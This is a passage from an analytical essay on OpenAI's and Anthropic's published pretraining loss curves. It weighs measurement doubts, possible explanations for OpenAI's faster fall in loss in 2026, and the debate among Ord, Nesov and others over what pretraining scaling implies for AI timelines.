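The pace of 2026 may also be less unusual than it looks from the two lines. GPT-3.5 came out in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the loss fell by 0.08 in at most 15 months, or at least 0.064 per year. If we date GPT-3.5 to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the rate was about 0.27 per year, faster than in 2026. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but OpenAI may have returned to an earlier pace after a long interruption.

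Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, although GPT-5.5 came out more than a year later. Part of the improvement in early 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main product up to a level its largest model had already reached. The similar losses fit Nesov's suggestion that the two models might come from the same pretraining run, but different runs can also end at the same loss.

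OpenAI's best base model got better at predicting text with GPT-4.5, so the claim that base models stopped improving at this is false for that model. If the measurements are sound, the claim is close to true for the models that most of OpenAI's customers used between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

### Doubts about the measurements

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The vocabulary grew from about 100,000 tokens (cl100k) to about 200,000 (o200k). A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, so equally good predictions have a higher loss per token.

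Suppose the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code. A model as good as GPT-4 would then score 0.91 / 0.95 = 0.96. A model that scored 0.91 would have improved to 0.91 × 0.95 = 0.86 on the old scale, a gain more than half as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 that would not appear in the chart. The 5% is only an illustration. The problem disappears if OpenAI divided the loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

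Another problem is that the loss is measured only on code, and Toby Ord has objected that recent models train with more emphasis on code. A developer that doubles the share of code in its training text should get a lower loss on code without a larger run or a better method. Raschka, who is more confident in the chart, also expects some future gains to come from working out how much code to include. Patel and Han (2026) avoided using loss for the same reason when they experimented with old and new training text in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Qwen2.5's poor loss on the Pile showed how large such effects can be.

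The best evidence against Ord's objection comes from open models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one kind of text also did well on the others, and Ivanov concludes that the focus on code doesn't matter much. But these models range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and a much larger model should predict every kind of text better. The correlation can therefore be strong even if differences in training text change the loss on code between models of similar size. Results for the individual collections of text also agreed less well than the averages.

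OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. This matters less for comparing its own models, because an unusually easy or difficult sample would affect all of them in a similar way. But the small size makes it harder to know whether the results apply to other code, let alone to other text.

Release dates can also distort the slope. If the wait between the end of training and release fell from seven months, as with GPT-4, to two months during 2026, models released over nine months would have finished training over a span of 14 months. A slope of 0.156 per year by release date would then be 0.10 per year by training end date.

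Ord worries more broadly that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. Three possible errors give the worry some support, because each would make the curve look flatter at first or steeper later. An uncorrected tokenizer change would hide improvement after GPT-4, while more code in recent training text and shorter waits before release would exaggerate improvement in 2026. The chart is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI's base models improved seven times faster in 2026 than that they improved faster at all.

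### What a flat loss says about a hidden scale-up

To convert a change in loss into a change in effective compute, we need to know the floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have. The DeepMind formula puts it at 1.69, but for different text and a different tokenizer, and GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code is already 0.91. The formula also puts GPT-4 only 0.14 above the floor, but OpenAI has since reduced the loss on its code by 0.15. If OpenAI is right that its models can enter the 0.68 to 0.70 range, the floor must be lower than that.

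The table shows how much the answer depends on the floor. The only result it uses from the DeepMind formula is that doubling compute removes about 10% of the loss above the floor when parameters and tokens grow in balance.

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute from 0.99 to 0.91 | Growth from 0.91 to 0.76 | Loss after tenfold growth from 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7-fold | 3.2-fold | 0.64 |
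| 0.30 | 2.2-fold | 6.3-fold | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 3.2-fold | 19-fold | 0.79 |
| 0.60 | 4.5-fold | 74-fold | 0.82 |
| 0.65 | 5.7-fold | 270-fold | 0.83 |

Depending on which of these floors we assume, the fall from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 could represent anything from a threefold to a 270-fold increase in effective compute. The comparison with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 varies less, with the fall between 2.1 and 3.2 times as large when both are measured in doublings of effective compute.

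Going by the last column, if effective compute had grown tenfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the loss should have fallen by at least 0.08, as much as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Someone reading the chart would be unlikely to describe a drop that large as little difference. An uncorrected tokenizer change of the size in the example above could hide growth of 1.4- to 3.5-fold, but not tenfold. The chart is therefore evidence against a large hidden scale-up in OpenAI's main models, at least for the kind of progress that improves code prediction. It is hard to reconcile with estimates that effective compute grew hundreds or thousands of times, most of which are based on benchmark scores and so include post-training.

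Efficiency gains could still have gone into cheaper models. Erdil's estimate implies that GPT-4o has about 35 billion active parameters, an eighth of GPT-4's leaked count. According to the DeepMind formula, a model of that size trained with GPT-4's methods would need about 380 trillion training tokens, 29 times as many as GPT-4 had, and 3.7 times the compute to match GPT-4's loss. This calculation does not depend on the floor.

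Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 1.8 times GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4o matched GPT-4's loss, its training was therefore about twice as efficient, and OpenAI used the gain to make a model that needs an eighth of the arithmetic per token. But estimates of GPT-4o's training compute range from half to five times GPT-4's. At the low end, the efficiency gain would be about sevenfold. At the high end, there would be no gain, because the extra training compute alone could make up for the model's smaller size. OpenAI's main models came to need less arithmetic per token at about the same loss, but without reliable figures for training compute, we can't say how much of that reduction came from better methods.

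### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026, partly in return for OpenAI's openness. Anthropic measured its models on different data from OpenAI's, so a loss of 0.9 on one chart isn't equivalent to 0.9 on the other, and only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat, according to METR's reading of the two curves as reported by Techkoll. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's data. METR thinks the different starting slopes may explain part of this. A lab whose loss was already falling steadily would show a smaller change of pace than one whose loss had been flat, even if both improved equally fast afterwards.

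Anthropic's loss fell steadily, which suggests that the flat period was particular to OpenAI. If the whole industry had run out of ways to improve pretraining after GPT-4, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off too. The fall also fits rough estimates of Anthropic's training compute, which show substantial growth by 2025. But better data could have produced the same curve without larger runs, and Anthropic's chart, like OpenAI's, plots loss against time rather than compute.

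### Why did OpenAI's loss fall faster in 2026?

In a LessWrong reply to Cotra and Denain, gw gives the most detailed explanation of the break, arguing that it follows from facts that were already widely known. With Spud (GPT-5.5), gw says, OpenAI solved its problems with scaling up pretraining and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In this account, OpenAI also had a large stock of chips not yet used for bigger pretraining runs, which allowed several further increases in quick succession.

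The dates are consistent with this. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. Based on the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretraining run, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That would put five to six months between Spud and that model. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time for one complete run, or for several that overlapped.

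The size of the improvement is also plausible. OpenAI's research and development compute grew about 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, which would be 7.3-fold over two years at the same rate. Training efficiency improved 1.57- to 2.7-fold per year, or 2.5- to 7.3-fold over two years, according to the two middle estimates that don't rely on catching up with other labs' models. Together, these would raise effective compute 18- to 53-fold. If the floor is 0.50, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 needs a 19-fold increase in effective compute. Two years of ordinary progress, released over a few months, could therefore account for the whole fall if the floor is around 0.50 or lower. If the floor is 0.60, that progress would be somewhat too little.

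gw does not claim that this account is certainly true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. Its weakest point is GPT-4.5. OpenAI did complete a much larger run in that period, and the run did lower the loss. What OpenAI failed to do was turn a larger base model into its main product, so "failed to scale up pretraining" is too strong.

A competing explanation is that AI agents sped up the research itself. If gw is right that OpenAI was drawing on a backlog of research and spare chips, the loss should fall more slowly once that backlog is used up. If agents have permanently raised the pace of research, the steep decline could last longer. The data cover less than a year after the break, which is too short to distinguish the two explanations.

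### Why the capability indices did not break

If base models suddenly improved much faster, we might expect benchmark scores to do the same, but METR found no break at the corresponding time in either Epoch AI's capability index or its own METR Capability Index. In a research note on 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens to work towards an answer. Both indices let a model write as much as it needs, so getting better at using many tokens can raise its scores while the loss hardly changes. METR describes such notes as unfinished work, less reviewed than its reports.

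OpenAI's early reasoning models may have improved without a change in the base model. On Epoch AI's index, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025. Epoch AI presumes that o1 and the preview of o3 were both built on GPT-4o. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI also says that reasoning before an answer does not lower the loss.

Differences between labs support the same view. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but that the acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations, and that Anthropic adopted it later. Kaplan reports that such training greatly raised scores on the index but barely changed loss.

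OpenAI's scores accelerated in 2024 while its pretraining loss was flat. In 2026 the loss fell faster, but the scores stayed on their trend. METR's explanation easily accounts for the 2024 pattern, but it fits 2026 only if gains from reasoning slowed at about the time that pretraining improved. Otherwise, better base models should have added to those gains and pushed the scores above their old trend. Gains from reasoning could have slowed if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reasoning to pretraining, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

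We would also expect no break if part of the fall in loss is specific to OpenAI's code. Measuring the same 13 models on several kinds of text, with a correction for tokenizers, would help separate these explanations. OpenAI could do this without revealing any model's size.

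## What follows for forecasts of AI progress?

In 2025, forecasters drew opposite conclusions from GPT-4.5's weak reception. Some lengthened their timelines (their estimates of when AI will match people at most work) because they thought labs had tried larger pretraining runs, found them disappointing and moved on. Others replied that labs had barely tried larger runs.

### The case for longer timelines

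The forum post *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, whose author appears in the comments as Noah, sets out the first inference. With its steps made explicit, it runs:

1. Larger pretraining runs kept beating sceptics' predictions, and this was a main reason to expect human-level AI soon.
2. Labs then trained GPT-4.5 with nearly ten times GPT-4's compute, and Grok 3 with even more.
3. Both models disappointed people, and within months OpenAI said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.
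4. Further increases in pretraining will therefore probably help less than forecasters assumed.
5. Anyone who expected human-level AI soon because of pretraining should now expect it later.

Noah argues that if the success of a large run would move a forecast one way, failure should move it equally far the other way. Probability theory requires only that the two changes cancel out when each is weighted by its probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and an 80% chance that the next large run will succeed. If success would raise the 50% to 55%, failure has to lower it to 30%. People who were confident in scaling should therefore change their forecasts more after a failure than Noah's rule suggests.

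But a disappointing run doesn't undo the earlier successes. Noah accepts that forecasters shouldn't return to their views from before scaling, and partly agrees with a commenter who says pretraining only has to produce base models good enough for reinforcement learning to turn into automated AI researchers.

Toby Ord makes a more careful version of the argument. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, he separates three things that people often run together:

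- the scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with more parameters, data or compute
- the yearly growth in the compute that labs use to pretrain frontier models
- the practical value of each tenfold increase in that compute.

Ord is neutral about whether the scaling laws will hold. He thinks yearly growth has fallen from more than tenfold to less than threefold. He also thinks each tenfold increase is worth less than before, possibly because models have already been trained on most books and the data now being added is mostly things like Reddit comments. In his example, a model trains on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its loss would keep falling, but more rhymes would not make it more useful.

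He concludes that pretraining's contribution to AI progress has roughly halved since the years before GPT-4. Slower growth in training compute could explain most of this, even if each tenfold increase was worth as much as before. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold per year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, not tenfold, and Nesov's estimates for the leading models imply 2.2- to 2.8-fold per year from GPT-4 to late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the later pace is 52% to 68% of the earlier one.

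How much a slowdown in pretraining would delay AI milestones depends on how much progress came from pretraining. If it accounted for half, halving its contribution would slow overall progress by a quarter, and a milestone four years away would take 5.3 years instead. This assumes that nothing else speeds up.

### The case that labs barely tried

Vladimir Nesov replied to Noah, who later put the reply to Ord. It can be reconstructed as follows:

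1. Earlier whole-numbered GPT models differed by about a hundredfold in compute, but GPT-4.5 used only about ten times as much as GPT-4.
2. People compared GPT-4.5 with newer models that may already have used about four times GPT-4's compute, which leaves a difference of only about threefold.
3. A threefold increase that fails to impress says little about a hundredfold one.
4. The training clusters of 2028 to 2030 could be 120 to 250 times as powerful as the one that he thinks trained GPT-4.5.
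5. The returns to the next large increase are therefore still untested.

Nesov estimates that the largest training systems grew from 24,000 A100s in 2022 to 100,000 H100s in 2024 and 400,000 newer chips in 2026, raising their peak speed about twelvefold every two years. On a logarithmic scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is only a third of the increase from 2022 to 2028.

His threefold figure is doubtful because it relies on his high estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4o and similar models. With Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o and the midpoint of the hardware estimates for GPT-4.5, the difference is about sevenfold.

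Nesov also proposes comparing GPT-4.5 with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1. After adjusting for their greater sparsity and for overtraining, he estimates that GPT-4.5 has a 70- to 140-fold advantage in effective compute, close to the increase he expects by 2028. This comparison is a harder test for his side, since few people saw a gap that large between the models. But the adjustment leaves out improvements in data and other methods, which would reduce GPT-4.5's advantage. R1 also had reasoning training.

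A hundredfold increase in training compute over GPT-4 was hardly possible in 2025. Transformer calculates that it would have taken 800,000 H100s running for months, when OpenAI had around 500,000 chips for all its work. It describes the result as a temporary pause.

A third possibility is that OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining and failed until 2026, as gw claims. The delay would then reflect OpenAI's difficulty in carrying out such runs, and we could infer little from it about the value of a successful one.

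### What GPT-4.5's reception can show

Ord doesn't accept that GPT-4.5 was on trend. He asks whether OpenAI gave it the post-training that had improved the original GPT-4. If OpenAI did, ten times the compute added little. If it didn't, he asks why the company put so little effort into its most expensive model. If a reasoning version would have been too slow or costly, he counts that as a serious drawback of larger models.

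OpenAI had a good reason to work on smaller models first. In Epoch AI's example, spending $2 million on reasoning training saves $180 million of pretraining. A lab would make that choice even if the returns to pretraining had not changed, so OpenAI's decision shows only that reinforcement learning was a better use of additional money in 2025.

GPT-4.5 also looked worse because users compared it with reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o a capability score of 127 and o3 a score of 149, although their pretraining losses were roughly the same. (Epoch AI's index has o3 at 147.) Models without reasoning gained about 6 points per year on that index, so a 20-point gain would have taken them more than three years. GPT-4.5 had a better base model but no reasoning training.

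One participant in the exchange with Ord noted that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. Ord answered that benchmarks change too quickly to be decisive, and that getting about halfway up one benchmark was less than he had expected. The ratio also exaggerates the improvement, because a score can only rise tenfold if it starts at 10% or lower.

Ord's comparison with GPT-4 is harder to dismiss. He recalls that people were astonished when it replaced GPT-3.5. By the convention that each full version number represents a hundredfold increase in compute, which OpenAI staff confirm in *GPT 4.5*, the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would be half a step, like the move from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If it also took about ten times the compute, the size of the increase can't fully explain why GPT-4.5 impressed people less. But GPT-4 had no reasoning models to compete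 with, and OpenAI had spent less time improving GPT-3.5 through post-training than it later spent on GPT-4's successors.

In OpenAI's own data, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses on code. GPT-4.5 disappointed people in 2025, but a base model about as good at predicting code supported OpenAI's flagship a year later. GPT-4.5 therefore probably failed as a product more because of its price and missing reasoning training than because better pretraining lacked value.

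The reception is good evidence that ten times the pretraining compute, without reasoning training, did not produce a competitive product in early 2025. It is much weaker evidence that each tenfold increase had become less valuable, and it is very little evidence about what another hundredfold increase would do.

### How the arguments switch measures

Noah's argument depends on the compute of the largest runs and on how much more useful the resulting models were. Ord's argument about slower growth depends on the training compute of leading models, and Nesov's on the compute that future runs will use. Each argument becomes misleading when someone supports it with a different measure:

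| Evidence | Conclusion that doesn't follow | Why it doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models have fewer parameters | Labs use less training compute | Meta kept its 70-billion-parameter model the same size from Llama 2 to Llama 3 but trained it with more compute |
| OpenAI's main model used about twice GPT-4's compute | Nobody tried a much larger run | OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and xAI trained Grok 3 |
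| Loss keeps falling with more compute | Each increase is as useful as the last | In Ord's nursery-rhyme example, loss falls without making the model more useful |
| Clusters will be 120 times as powerful | Pretraining runs will be 120 times as large | Labs can use the chips for reinforcement learning, experiments or customers |

Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's compute from benchmark scores, so Ord's figure of about twice GPT-4's compute is also weak evidence that OpenAI's main model improved without much more compute.

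Serving costs cause a similar confusion. Nesov says that labs lacked the hardware to serve larger models cheaply. Ord replies that this helps explain the stall and doesn't refute it. Both can be right about 2025, but forecasts depend on the cause, because new racks can remove a shortage of memory within a year or two, while a shortage of good text could last. Ord calls the slump "at least" temporary and possibly permanent, so a forecaster who accepts his description of 2025 still has to decide what caused it.

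In the exchange about pretraining, he says that pretraining's push has already halved since GPT-4. But in February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he predicts that the push from compute scaling as a whole will halve. The second claim also covers reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so evidence of a pretraining slump can't establish it alone.

### Progress while pretraining was flat

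AI progress did not slow when OpenAI's base models stopped improving much. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) uses METR's measure of the length of tasks, in human working time, that models complete with 50% success. That length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but it doubled every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. It grows 3.3-fold in a year at the historical pace and 6.5-fold at the 2025 pace.

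One reading is that AI can progress without larger pretraining runs. Another is that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning made up for the missing growth, but could do so with little extra compute only once. The second reading rests on how total training compute grows. If a lab starts with 100 units of pretraining compute and 1 unit of reinforcement learning compute, increasing the latter tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, so the two together less than double the total. A third raises it to 1,100, more than five times the previous total.

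Epoch AI made the same point and expected the rapid growth in post-training to last little more than another year. In February 2026, Ord thought that labs could increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold once more before it matched pretraining compute. He thought they could then afford another tenfold increase, because GPT-4.5 had shown that a lab could pay for a run ten times as large.

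Ord also argues that longer answers account for most of the gains from reasoning training. Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its base model. He estimates how well 3.7 would do with answers as short as the older model's, and attributes the rest of the improvement to length:

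| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics competition) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers took about 30 times as many tokens, and a developer pays for them every time someone uses the model. The analysis covers just two models, and when Epoch AI looked at the same data earlier, it attributed only about half the gain to length.

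Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that matching the gain from reasoning 100 times longer takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If the relationship holds for smaller increases, the two further tenfold increases in reinforcement learning that Ord thought labs could afford would give about the same gain as reasoning ten times longer.

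Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls quickly. An answer that is too expensive today may therefore be affordable in a year. This weakens Ord's claim that the extra cost will persist, although the leading models will still be expensive if each new gain requires much longer reasoning.

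The record so far is mixed. The single speed-ups that nostalgebraist finds for OpenAI and Anthropic fit the idea that each lab switched to reasoning once. But if the gains had run out, we would expect the labs to have returned to their old pace, and neither has.

Reinforcement learning still depends on pretraining, because it needs a base model that already succeeds at some of the tasks. Nesov expects a better base model to make a better reasoning model. Ord adds that reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on tasks whose answers a program can check, so benchmarks may exaggerate how much models have improved at everything else.

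### The return of pretraining gains in 2026

OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, which is evidence against the view that pretraining was finished. By Noah's symmetrical rule, forecasters who lengthened their timelines because pretraining stalled should now shorten them.

Ord's view is more compatible with the new data. In early February, before the loss data were public, he predicted that labs would return to pretraining to get what they could from it, and that the future would look like a mixture of 2025 and 2022–24. He defines scaling as adding more chips, not as improving training efficiency, so his doubts about scaling would largely stand if better methods caused most of the fall in loss. If larger runs caused most of it, his claim that compute growth had slowed would no longer describe OpenAI, though each increase in compute could still help less than before.

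METR found no break in the capability indices to match the fall in loss. That gives Ord some support, because much better text prediction did not bring a visible jump in measured ability. But he had also expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026, and the indices didn't show one. His main prediction, that progress will slow appreciably from 2027 onwards, can't be checked yet.

Nesov was right to expect larger runs, but they came sooner than he predicted. After Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro came out, he expected the next step in late 2026 or early 2027. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and he now thinks its pretraining may have taken about 60 times GPT-4's compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is almost nine-tenths of the way to a hundredfold increase. If he is right, "barely tried" no longer describes the period since GPT-4. The returns to larger pretraining runs are still hard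 to isolate, because labs scaled up reinforcement learning at the same time.

It is hard to tell why Anthropic's models improved faster in late 2025. Nesov's account of Claude Opus 4.5 would partly credit a larger pretraining run, while nostalgebraist suspects reinforcement learning. The models' loss had been falling steadily before then, which favours nostalgebraist's explanation, but the timing fits both.

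Nesov expects pretraining to keep helping for at least two more years. He estimates that a leading model in 2028 will have about 20 times the effective compute of one in 2026, after allowing for greater sparsity and a shortage of new text. He guesses that the improvement will be about as large as the one from GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Mythos 5. From 2028 to 2031, he expects a step about two-thirds as large on a logarithmic scale, spread over three years instead of two, which is a little under half the yearly pace of 2026 to 2028.

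So by Nesov's own figures, pretraining's contribution to AI progress would halve, but from 2028 instead of after GPT-4. He expects spending limits to slow the growth in compute around 2030 unless an AI company earns something like a trillion dollars a year. A forecaster who expects human-level AI before 2028 can largely ignore this slowdown. For anyone who expects it in the 2030s, both Ord's and Nesov's views are reasons not to extrapolate from the growth in pretraining compute in the early 2020s.
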